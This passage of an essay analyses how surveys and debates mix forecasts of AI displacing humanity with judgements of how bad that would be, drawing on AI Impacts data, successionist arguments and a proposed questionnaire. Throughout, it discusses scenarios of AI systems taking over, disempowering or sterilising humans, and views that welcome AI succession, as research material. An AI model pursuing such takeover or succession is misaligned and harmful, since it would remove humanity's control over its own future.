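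Anyone who answers differently has to name a difference that remains once the final values are the same. *Why I am not a successionist* points to the kind of process involved. It contrasts our descent from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The writer objects to the llamas' takeover even though they are good and nobody dies violently. But the story changes two things at once, since the llamas do not descend from the chimps and the chimps never agreed to be sterilised.

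Separating ancestry from consent takes four versions. In all four, the beings who run the world in the year 3000 are conscious, live well and have the same values, which are very far from ours. Carla, from earlier, cares about the survival of the species, and Emil is new. The ratings are invented, and 100 is again an extinction that nobody chose.

| Who runs the world | How it came about | Carla | Emil |
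|---|---|---|---|
| Human descendants | Each generation accepted a small change | 10 | 10 |
| Human descendants | A government rewrote its children's minds by force | 30 | 85 |
| AI systems | Each generation freely handed over a little more and had fewer children | 90 | 15 |
| AI systems | They took over and sterilised everybody | 95 | 90 |

A comparison of gentle human change with an AI coup uses only the top and bottom rows. Carla's rating rises by 85 points between them and Emil's by 80, so the two seem to agree. The middle rows show that ancestry accounts for most of Carla's objection and almost none of Emil's. Emil would accept a gradual, voluntary transfer to AI systems, which Carla would fight. He would also fight a government programme that she dislikes but could tolerate.

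Some critics reject the premise that the values of human descendants and AI successors would be equally far from ours. They argue that humans differ only modestly from one another, while possible AI systems vary enormously. Some might have nothing that deserves to be called values, such as a swarm of machines that only copies itself. This is a good reason to fear AI more, but it is a forecast of which successors we would get. Someone who gives human descendants a 5% chance of drifting that far and AI systems a 70% chance would assign fourteen times as much expected badness to AI, even if they rated the two outcomes as equally bad. Doubts about whether machines can feel work similarly. If the gap between the ratings closes when the question stipulates that both kinds of successor are conscious, those doubts explained the gap.

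Another reply is that a transfer of power to AI could be impossible to undo, whereas when human values drift over generations, each generation can argue with the next and sometimes win. Christiano's wish to keep options open would therefore justify different answers to Hanson's two cases without any preference for biological humans. But a questioner could again stipulate that both changes were reversible or that neither was.

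Hanson noted that long discussion narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) on nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change, but left a large gap on AI. He suspects that the people who fear AI most are those who most readily see it as an outsider. One of his readers suggested a simpler explanation, that the other three risks have a historical record or settled science that makes opinions converge, and AI does not. The gap alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. Another reader observed that Hanson seemed to accept that AI would eventually end biological humanity and not to mind, so he disagreed with people who fear AI about values, not about what would happen.

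### The debate over "our extinction"

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on a single statement. Readers marked how far they agreed that an extra person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by increasing the value of "futures where we survive". A footnote in the *Discussion Thread* defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. The organisers explained that most of the expected value of the future probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish.

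Under that definition, an AI that killed every human and survived would not have caused extinction. One voter wrote that the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so they ignored it and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Another followed the footnote and reasoned that nearly all the danger from AI concerned the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans died, so they voted the other way. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is the most important thing to prevent could have cast either vote. A third participant assumed that the second had misread the scale.

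An organiser then suggested editing the footnote so that worlds with morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, and worlds where an AI without consciousness or moral value had replaced humans would count as extinction. A participant objected that this built a moral judgement into the definition. Carla and Dev's forecasts show how much difference the edit would make. Both give a 15% chance of human extinction with flourishing AI successors and a 10% chance of extinction with nothing of value afterwards. Suppose Carla thinks no machine mind has moral value.

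| What counts as extinction | Carla's probability | Dev's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every human is dead | 25% | 25% |
| No intelligent life from Earth remains | 0% | 0% |
| No morally valuable minds remain | 25% | 10% |

The edit would have made people who agree about the future appear to disagree about it. The original footnote avoids this, but it groups Carla and Dev together even though she wants to keep humans in charge and he wants the AI successors to flourish. Both aims count as improving futures in which "we" survive.

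William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the movement, had expected the word "extinction" to cause trouble. He distinguished human extinction from total extinction, the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, and listed four things a person could work on:

1. making sure that there is a future for Earth-originating intelligent life at all;
2. making human-controlled futures better;
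3. making AI-controlled futures better;
4. making human-controlled futures more likely.

MacAskill expected more interesting disagreement over which of the four deserved priority than over whether the first outranked the other three. The participant who had objected to the edit proposed a debate that set the first and fourth against the second and third. Carla would then vote for more human futures and Dev for better AI futures, so the new wording would separate them. This grouping also matches the expected-badness formula, because work on the first and fourth changes the probability of different kinds of future, while work on the second and third changes how good or bad a given kind would be.

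Control is easier to agree on than moral value, because people with opposed values can usually recognise who is in charge. But dividing control between humans and AIs still requires deciding who counts as human. MacAskill's human category includes descendant species, posthumans and people uploaded to computers, so a digital copy of a person counts as human, but an AI that learned everything it knows from human writing does not. Hanson's question is about that boundary. A survey would have to define the boundary in the question itself, since at least one voter disregarded a footnote that contradicted ordinary usage.

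No version of the debate statement would have isolated what voters valued, because it asked where to send money and effort. Several voters agreed only because they saw little prospect of improving the long-term future by any other means. One voter who cared solely about reducing suffering saw nothing bad in extinction itself, and another thought humans would die out eventually whatever anyone did. Their votes reflected both what they valued and what they thought would work. To learn only what voters valued, someone would have to describe a future and ask how good or bad it was, leaving the allocation of resources for later.

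### Whether the details defeat the question

Christiano, Faggella and Hanson give strong reasons to distrust an answer to the unqualified question of whether AI displacing humans would be bad. They do not show that more specific questions would fail, and Christiano's gamble is a specific question with a usable answer. The four versions of the question described earlier cover what the successors are like and whether people chose their own end. Their arguments add who the successors descend from, what the alternative was and whether anyone could reverse the change.

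Five features with two settings each make 32 possible futures, and eight make 256. Few respondents would rate them all carefully, but most will not need to. An interviewer can ask what a respondent would want to know before answering, then pose the question with each setting of that feature and see whether the answer changes. This can show what the respondent means by "it depends", although people also say that to avoid answering.

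Some parts of the valuation are matters of degree. A commenter on *There are two moral worldviews* suggested that people differ more in how fast they are comfortable moving than in which of two camps they belong to. He asked how much risk a society may take to advance, how much agreement it needs before choosing between genetic editing, mind uploading and AI, and how much control it should exert over later generations. Someone who refuses to be called a successionist or its opposite may answer these questions readily. The outcome can also fall between human rule and AI rule. Forethought raises the possibility of a deal in which present human values govern the region of space around us and AI systems use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. A person who rejects replacement on Earth might accept that deal, and a questionnaire that offered only human rule or AI rule would not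 record this view.

Christiano's 25% could fall to zero or rise above 90%, partly because he doesn't know which AI systems people will build and partly because he hasn't decided what makes a mind's achievements worth having. Specifying the successors in detail would remove the first doubt but not the second, which is about morality itself. He could still give a best guess and a range for each version, and a range that stayed wide after every detail was fixed would show that the remaining doubt was moral. This is the strongest surviving part of the view, because some thoughtful people are still working out their valuation, and any single number they give will look more certain than it is.

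Suppose, though, that a respondent says the answer depends on the successors, and the interviewer then describes conscious ones who live well, share most human values, and inherit the world slowly and with everyone's consent. The respondent still says it would be bad, and keeps saying so as the interviewer adds whatever else the respondent asks for. The rejections then amount to an answer, which is that replacing humans would be bad whatever the successors are like. Yampolskiy, as Faggella reports him, holds this position openly. It is coherent, but a commenter on *Alignment and succession* argued that nobody is yet justified in holding it, because even though many forms of successionism are obviously bad, others might not be.

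The interviewer should change the alternative to AI succession before concluding that someone's opposition is absolute. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects even an AI successor that would produce more objective good than our descendants, but holds that trying to build a worthy one would still be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly inevitable. If every version of the question offered continued human rule as the alternative, someone with this view would reject the successor each time and look as absolute as Yampolskiy. Adding a version in which the only alternative is that nobody survives would distinguish the two views.

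## Surveys that ask how likely and how bad

A survey has to ask the same people how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be to show whether the two answers vary independently. Most surveys on AI risk ask for a single answer, and several describe the outcome as good or bad in the question, so respondents can't give their own view.

### What AI Impacts asked about the long run

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts asked all of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question began "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." AI Impacts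 then asked "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be", and specified the impact "on humanity, in the long run".

Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of impact: "extremely good" (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

In the peer-reviewed account of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many were uncertain, with 64% giving some probability to both extremes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one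 at least a 5% chance.

These figures are forecasts of how good or bad the outcome of HLMI will be, not judgements of a specified future. Respondents had to imagine the futures that HLMI might bring, judge each one and report only the total probability they gave to each grade, so two people who give 5% to "extremely bad" may have different futures in mind.

The question also gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" impact, so respondents who follow the instructions must grade it that way whatever their own values. Dev, the successionist from earlier, gives a 15% probability to human extinction followed by a flourishing AI civilisation and 10% to extinction with nothing of value afterwards. Suppose those figures already assume HLMI. By his own values, only the second outcome is extremely bad, so he should answer 10%, but if he follows the instructions he will answer 25%.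 The words "on humanity" push him the same way, because he may well think that extinction would be terrible for humanity and good for the universe. If he answers 25%, nobody reading the results can tell that more than half of that figure is for an outcome he would welcome.

### One number for extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions more directly about extinction. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named or the time allowed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same survey, gives the means and medians for 2023.

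| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Every row gives one number for extinction and disempowerment combined. Suppose Gita and Henrik both answer 10%, but Gita splits it into 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and Henrik does the reverse. If both rate extinction at 100 on the scale used earlier and disempowerment at 20, Gita's expected badness is 9 + 0.2 = 9.2, and Henrik's is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Gita should then be willing to give up more than three times as much as Henrik to avoid these outcomes, even though they have the same values and gave the same survey answer.

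The words "similarly" and "severe" also require a value judgement, as "loss of humanity's potential" does. Carla would call a comfortable life under AI rule severe disempowerment and answer 60%. Dev, who makes the same forecast, might not consider it severe and might answer 25%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, called the answers contradictory. Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the question about losing control should never get a higher answer than the question about AI advances in general, but its mean answer was about three points higher. He suspected a conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. He also warned against reading much into a median that moves from 5% to 10%, because hardly anybody answers 7%, so the median jumps as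 soon as more than half of people answer 10% or more.

A commenter on his post proposed that the answers would be consistent if some respondents believed that severe disempowerment was good. The commenter soon withdrew this, having misread which questions Mowshowitz was comparing. The idea does apply to another pair of answers, though. Take a respondent who thinks that extinction and severe disempowerment would both be extremely bad, and that HLMI would make them no less likely. For that person,

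P(extremely bad, given HLMI) ≥ P(extinction or severe disempowerment, given HLMI) ≥ P(extinction or severe disempowerment)

Extinction or severe disempowerment should be no more likely than an "extremely bad" outcome given HLMI, because such outcomes are only some of the extremely bad ones and HLMI doesn't reduce the danger. The average answers break this rule, since the mean was 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about seven points higher than the 9% for "extremely bad".

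Some respondents may have been thinking of a kind of disempowerment that they would rate "on balance bad" or better. If so, the gap reflects people who expect humans to lose power and don't regard that as the worst thing that could happen. But wording alone moved the average by three points between the first two rows of the table, where a difference in values could not explain the change. Respondents may also answer differently when they divide 100% among five options than when they give a single percentage. Each respondent answered both kinds of question, so the individual records would show how many gave the extinction-or-disempowerment question the higher figure. Finding out why would require a follow-up question.

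Grace and colleagues draw the opposite inference. Because the medians for the two kinds of question are close, they think most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined might have been extinction or severe disempowerment. That is plausible for the typical respondent, but the closeness of the medians is little evidence about the minority who would welcome displacement.

### The newest survey and its imitators

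AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for analysis. The median answer to the first of the three questions rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so much of the median's doubling comes from the rounding that Mowshowitz described. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. According to the political writer Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

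The rise could mean that more researchers expect extinction, that more expect a loss of human control, or that more would call such a loss severe, and a single figure can't show which. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. Andrew Critch's estimate that 1% to 10% of AI developers would accept extinction concerns many of the same people, so the survey gives the weakest coverage of the group whose answers about values would matter most.

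Other surveys have copied the combination. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety at that year's Summit on Existential Security gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The question left out "severe", so a comfortable life under permanent AI rule would count. This difference alone makes the figures hard to compare with the one from AI Impacts, and the respondents also differed.

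The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of humanity's downfall by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper defined this as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence for any such catastrophe was very weak. Because the second half of the definition is about control, a respondent who expected AI systems to govern kindly could reasonably have given a high figure.

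*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. According to the paper, the answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. If so, a survey question that merges two outcomes has also shaped the answers chatbots give about the danger.

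Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues that asked about extinction alone. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These figures are lower than the usual answers to the merged question about extinction or disempowerment. The difference doesn't give the probability of disempowerment, though, because the respondents, dates and time limits all differ.

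### Why "how concerned are you?" takes one answer for two questions

Polls of the general public tend not to ask for probabilities. YouGov, for example, has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Either Anna or Ben could again answer "not concerned". "Very concerned" is only a little clearer, because it could come from someone who thinks the end is probable or from someone who gives it a small chance but worries about how terrible it would be.

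AI Impacts met the same difficulty in 2023 when it asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues note that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of researchers. The scenario closest to displacement, in which AI systems pursuing the wrong goals gain great power and leave humans with less say in what happens, ranked near the bottom for extreme concern. Researchers may have thought it unlikely, or they may have thought machines making decisions would be less bad than deepfakes.

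The 2024 survey gave a similar order. Portfolio reports that 83% chose substantial or extreme concern for false information and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The 46% would be surprisingly low if concern followed expected badness. Someone who is certain that deepfakes will spread, and rates the result at 5, has an expected badness of 5. A researcher who gives AI-caused extinction a 5% chance and rates it at 100 also gets 5, and half the respondents gave the merged outcome at least a 10% chance. Mowshowitz thought that a 10% chance of extinction ought to make anyone extremely concerned. To explain why it didn't, he suggested that people may voice the concerns that are socially expected of them, or may think about present-day AI when asked what worries them and about superhuman AI only when asked about the distant future.

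Answers to an open question about worries depend on how each concern ranks against the others, as well as on how likely and how bad it seems. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey by the British research programme Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), in which only 3% of AI researchers said that existential risk worried them most. Malicious use came first among the worries it lists, at 11%. RAI UK calls this a corrective to media hype. Portfolio, which puts the sample at over 4,000, points out that the survey doesn't refute AI Impacts, since a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other problems. Neither result shows what the researchers would say about a world without humans in charge.

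An agree-or-disagree statement can be double-barrelled too. In 2022, another group asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed. The 64% who disagreed included people who thought no catastrophe was plausible and may have included people who expected one less bad than a nuclear war. Similarly, Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. Experts may expect different events than the public does, or expect the same events and like them more.

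### Designs that ask for two answers

One remedy is to take the valuation out of the question. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters don't have to decide what counts as severe, and the answer can be checked in 2051. But these forecasts tell us almost nothing about displacement, because AI systems could come to run the world without any such event, and an event of this size could happen while humans stayed firmly in control.

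*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers between them. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks on probability of harm, severity and, separately, overall concern. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Because the same people gave all three ratings, a researcher can check whether concern follows probability, severity or their product, which the AI Impacts data don't allow.

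A severity scale based on deaths and dollars is still a poor measure of how bad people would find displacement. A peaceful transfer of power to AI systems that made everyone rich would score zero because it would kill nobody and lose no money, but Carla would rate it as a disaster.

Another design asks respondents how much risk they would accept. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Their estimate of the risk is a forecast, but their tolerance for it depends partly on what they value.

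The valuation can be worked out from the tolerance. Suppose leadership is worth *L* if no catastrophe happens, and a catastrophe has a badness of *b*. A person's tolerance *t* is the probability at which the gamble is no better than declining it:

(1 − *t*)*L* = *t* × *b*, so *b* = *L*(1 − *t*)/*t*

Someone who will accept a 5% risk rates the catastrophe as 19 times as bad as leadership is good, while someone who will accept 20% rates it as only 4 times as bad. If both estimate the risk at 10%, the first is over their limit and the second is not, and they disagree only about values. The share of people above their limit doesn't show whether people differ in their values or their forecasts, because it counts a person who estimates 2% and tolerates 1% together with one who estimates 60% and tolerates 50%. Tolerance also depends on more than values, since a practitioner who thinks a rival country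 will build the same systems anyway will accept a higher risk without minding a catastrophe any less.

Philipp Brauner and colleagues came closest to the ideal in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). They had about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts rate 71 statements about what AI might do. Each person rated how likely a development was as well as its risks, benefits and overall value, so Anna and Ben would have given visibly different answers. On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely and more valuable than the public did. But the statements cover medicine, work, art and war, so the averages can't show what people think about AI taking control of humanity.

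The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has run an online survey that asks people when they expect superintelligence, whether they want it and who should control it. The first answer is a forecast and the second a preference, so a respondent can expect superintelligence soon and not want it. The question about control is the closest to displacement, but it mixes preferences with forecasts. Somebody might choose machines because they would rule well, or because human control seemed hopeless. The respondents were website visitors who chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the public.

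None of these surveys asks people to suppose that AI systems have replaced humans and then say how bad that would be. No other published poll of the public or of AI researchers seems to either. Hugo de Garis came closest with the audience votes he took after his talks, but he asked whether to accept a risk.

### How bad people think extinction is

Psychologists have asked the public to judge human extinction as a fixed outcome, but the question didn't involve AI. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it bears on only part of the judgement of whether AI displacing humans would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone can rank these. They asked which difference was greater, the one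 between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two.

Most respondents thought that extinction should be prevented, but fewer than a quarter of those who read the plain version thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. The others seem to have been counting deaths, and the first step, from 0% to 80%, has four times as many. More people chose the second step when the catastrophe sterilised its victims instead of killing them, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. Most chose it when told that survivors would build a very good future.

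In surveys about AI too, someone who says that extinction would be terrible may, like Farah, mainly mind the killing. Questioners also can't assume that people already have a settled view of how bad extinction would be, since a sentence about the future was enough to change many answers. However, the experiments didn't include any successors to humanity, so they don't show whether ordinary people would count a thriving AI civilisation as the good future that survivors would have built.

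### Whether the two ratings are independent

Asking two questions doesn't guarantee two separate answers, as research on how people judge technologies such as nuclear power suggests. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, found that people who thought a technology highly beneficial tended to think it low in risk, and that this link was stronger when they had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, people who read only about a technology's benefits often changed their minds about its risks, and vice versa. The researchers proposed that people base both answers on a general feeling of liking or disliking, which they called the affect heuristic.

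If this happens with AI, people who like the technology will rate displacement as unlikely and not so bad, while people who dislike it will rate it as likely and very bad. The two ratings would then rise and fall together, so a pollster would learn little more from asking both questions than from asking whether people like AI. Wishful thinking would weaken this link, since someone who finds the thought of displacement unbearable might refuse to believe it will happen.

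The correlation between likelihood and value ratings can be calculated across statements or across people. Suppose everybody rates better cancer diagnosis as likely and good, and AI control of humanity as unlikely and bad. The ratings are then strongly correlated across statements, even if people's likelihood ratings for AI control are unrelated to their value ratings for it. Only the correlation across people, for a single statement, shows whether those who think displacement more likely also think it worse. In a design such as Brauner's, with many statements and many raters, readers need to know which correlation a published figure refers to.

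Even a correlation in the expected direction doesn't prove that feelings about one question influenced the answer to the other. A person may expect future AI systems to be conscious and highly capable, which are sensible reasons to think displacement both likelier and less bad. An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents that forecasters put the chance of AI rule at 5%, tell the other half that they put it at 50%, and then ask both groups how bad a fully described world under AI rule would be. Both groups are rating the same world, so the forecast shouldn't affect their ratings. If the second group rates its badness at 52 and the first at 60, perhaps because people come to accept what they expect, the forecast has shifted the rating by eight points.

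Forecasts themselves can change with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, with much lower estimates when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that it gives different people different versions of the same question because answers have proved sensitive to framing. Nobody has tested badness ratings of AI displacement this way, so we can't yet tell whether the forecasts or the badness ratings are the less stable part of an expected-badness calculation.

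### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is an original proposal, and nobody has tested it. As in the AI Impacts survey, respondents must divide 100% among a set of outcomes, but here the outcomes describe who is alive and who is in charge, and respondents decide how good or bad each one is.

1. "Here are five descriptions of the world in 2150. Divide 100% among them to show how likely you think each one is."
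   - A: Humans are alive and make the main decisions.
   - B: Humans are alive, AI systems make the main decisions, and humans could take control back.
   - C: Humans are alive, AI systems make the main decisions, and humans could not take control back.
   - D: No humans are alive, and AI systems continue.
   - E: No humans are alive, and no AI systems continue.
2. "Now suppose that each of B, C and D has come about, however unlikely you think it. Give each a number. 0 is as good as a world that humans go on running much as they do now. 100 is as bad as E. Use a number below 0 for a world that is better than today's."
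3. "In world D, suppose that people chose to have no more children and nobody suffered. What number would you give it if the AI systems were conscious and lived well? What if they felt nothing?"
4. "For each number you gave, what are the lowest and highest numbers that would still seem reasonable to you?"
5. "Suppose a new technology would end most serious disease, but might lead to world D. What is the largest chance of D that you would accept?"
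6. "What did you picture when you read about world D?"

Half the respondents, chosen at random, should get the second question before the first. If the order changes the average answers, one rating is affecting the other. Worlds B to D are the varieties of displacement, and World C is disempowerment. The survey avoids words such as "risk", "severe" or "catastrophe" until respondents have rated these worlds. The third question asks about the flourishing and unfeeling versions described earlier. The fourth lets respondents who share Christiano's doubts report how uncertain they are, and the fifth gives a second estimate of the valuation, using the tolerance formula. The last identifies people who rejected or altered the premise.

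Scoring starts by multiplying each person's probability for a world by their number for it. Two people's expected badness can then be compared, and the gap divides exactly into a part due to forecasts and a part due to valuations. With probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and badness ratings *b*₁ and *b*₂,

*p*₁*b*₁ − *p*₂*b*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2 + (*b*₁ − *b*₂) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

Carla gives displacement a probability of 60% and an average badness of 80, so her expected badness is 48. Anna's and Ben's are both 5, which is 43 points below hers.

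| Compared with Carla | Gap | Due to forecasts | Due to valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (5%, badness 100) | 43 | 49.5 | −6.5 |
| Ben (50%, badness 10) | 43 | 4.5 | 38.5 |

Anna differs from Carla only because she thinks displacement is so unlikely. She would mind it slightly more than Carla would, so the last figure in her row is negative. Ben's forecast is close to Carla's, and nine tenths of the difference between him and Carla comes from how bad they think displacement would be.

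Whoever runs such a survey has to multiply each person's probability by their badness rating before averaging. In a group made up equally of Annas and Bens, the average probability is 27.5% and the average badness is 55, which multiply to about 15. The average of the individual products is only 5, because the people who would mind displacement most are the ones who don't expect it. Publishing only the two averages would make this group look about three times as worried as any of its members.

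## How respondents avoid the question and what reduces it

That scoring works only if people answer the question as asked, and many won't. Faced with a fixed-outcome question, they can dispute what it stipulates, answer a slightly different question or say whatever sounds decent. The same reply can be a dodge from one person and a good objection from another.

### Six ways of not answering

The easiest way to avoid the question is to go back to probability. Anna, who rates displacement at 100, might answer that engineers would pull the plug long before AI systems ran anything, which leaves out the valuation she already has. The same reply is a fair objection from someone who has tried to picture the outcome and can't. It is also fair if the questioner plans to use the answer to set priorities, since a terrible outcome with almost no chance of happening may deserve no money.

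Other people accept the story but change a detail. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, gives whoever plugs in any experiences they like, including the feeling of loving and being loved. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because AI's language and facial expressions were too primitive. That may have been true of AI at the time, but it contradicts the story. Belshaw made a better objection, that two parts of the story conflict. People who know they are nothing special would find it odd to start rivalling Proust, so the machine would have to alter their minds so much that the person enjoying the result might be someone else.

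AI stories can fail in the same way. Asked about the "chosen" version of extinction, a respondent can fairly say that eight billion people would never all agree to stop having children unless somebody manipulated them. The questioner should then make the story more plausible, for example by having the population dwindle over a thousand years because most people in each generation want small families.

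Respondents can also evade the question by saying that humanity will survive without telling listeners that they count AI systems as part of it. The researcher who told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on in AI trained on human writing came close to this. Bostrom also uses "humanity" broadly, but he says so and gives a reason, so others can argue with him.

Some people avoid the question by calling the outcome inevitable. La Nación's September 2026 column *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* asks why anyone would keep developing a technology that could destroy human life. The usual answer is that its advance is inevitable, so responsible developers should get there first. The columnist calls this incomplete but not absurd. It is a reasonable answer to what developers should do, but it doesn't address how bad the outcome would be.

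"It depends" is the right first answer for anyone who thinks, as Christiano does, that the value of AI succession depends on the details. It becomes an evasion if the person never says which details matter, or keeps asking for more as the questioner supplies them and never reaches a judgement.

The socially safe reply is the hardest to detect because it looks like an answer. An AI executive on a conference stage will say that losing humanity would be a tragedy whether or not he believes it. The safe reply varies with the audience, so a guest at the "Worthy Successor" symposium may have felt some pressure to sound relaxed about extinction. People sometimes have a decent reason to give a safe reply, as when a legislator speaking on the record thinks it may be her job to state her constituents' view.

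| Reply | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| "It won't happen." | "Let's agree that it won't. If it did, how bad would it be?" |
| "The machines wouldn't really be happy." | "Which sentence of the description don't you believe?" |
| "Humanity will live on in the AI." | "Nobody with a human body is left. Is anything lost?" |
| "It's inevitable." | "Suppose you could prevent it at no cost. Would you?" |
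| "It depends." | "What one fact would you most like to know?" |
| "Of course it would be terrible." | None that the person couldn't answer just as safely |

### Douthat's question to Thiel

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel a question of this kind. After asking about people who see AI as a way to create a successor species or merge minds with machines, Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and asked whether that was right. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, prints what followed. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, twice began a sentence with "I would" and left it unfinished, and objected that there were "so many questions implicit in this". When Douthat asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he would also like "us to radically solve these problems".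 He went on to say that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, as Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*.

Douthat had asked two different questions. The first was about Thiel's preference and was leading, because "right?" invites a yes. The second was about what should happen, which brings in costs and alternatives. Douthat also didn't make clear what would count as the human race. That matters in a conversation about successor species, because a population of immortals with redesigned bodies could be seen as either the human race enduring or its replacement. Thiel's complaint was therefore fair, but he didn't say what the implicit questions were, so his reply amounted to an unexplained "it depends".

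Commentators have interpreted Thiel's answer differently. Torres takes his next remark as the real answer, that he wants humans to become immortal creatures fundamentally different from present ones. Thiel's "yes" would then cover those creatures too. Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species and want to escape the inferior beings around them. He also cites their interest in cryonics, floating cities and Mars, but that interest fits a wish to get away from governments and death at least as well as it fits contempt for people.

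Comment, a magazine that draws on Christian humanism, treats Thiel's pause as a "cultural tell" from the circles that build the technology, where affirming a human future now seems to need a caveat. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* calls Thiel thoughtful and articulate and finds nothing overtly monstrous in what he said, but its writer was disturbed by how abstractly he treated the most consequential questions of human existence. infoLibre's *Peter Thiel, el Apocalipsis y el Anticristo* gives a political explanation, that Thiel fears a single world government hostile to technology more than he fears a catastrophe, so he would hesitate over human survival if it required such a government. If that is correct, he was weighing alternatives that Douthat hadn't mentioned. An anonymous participant in a message-board thread, *Thiel Interview In New York Times*, offered the most charitable reading,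 that some of the questions were too general to answer.

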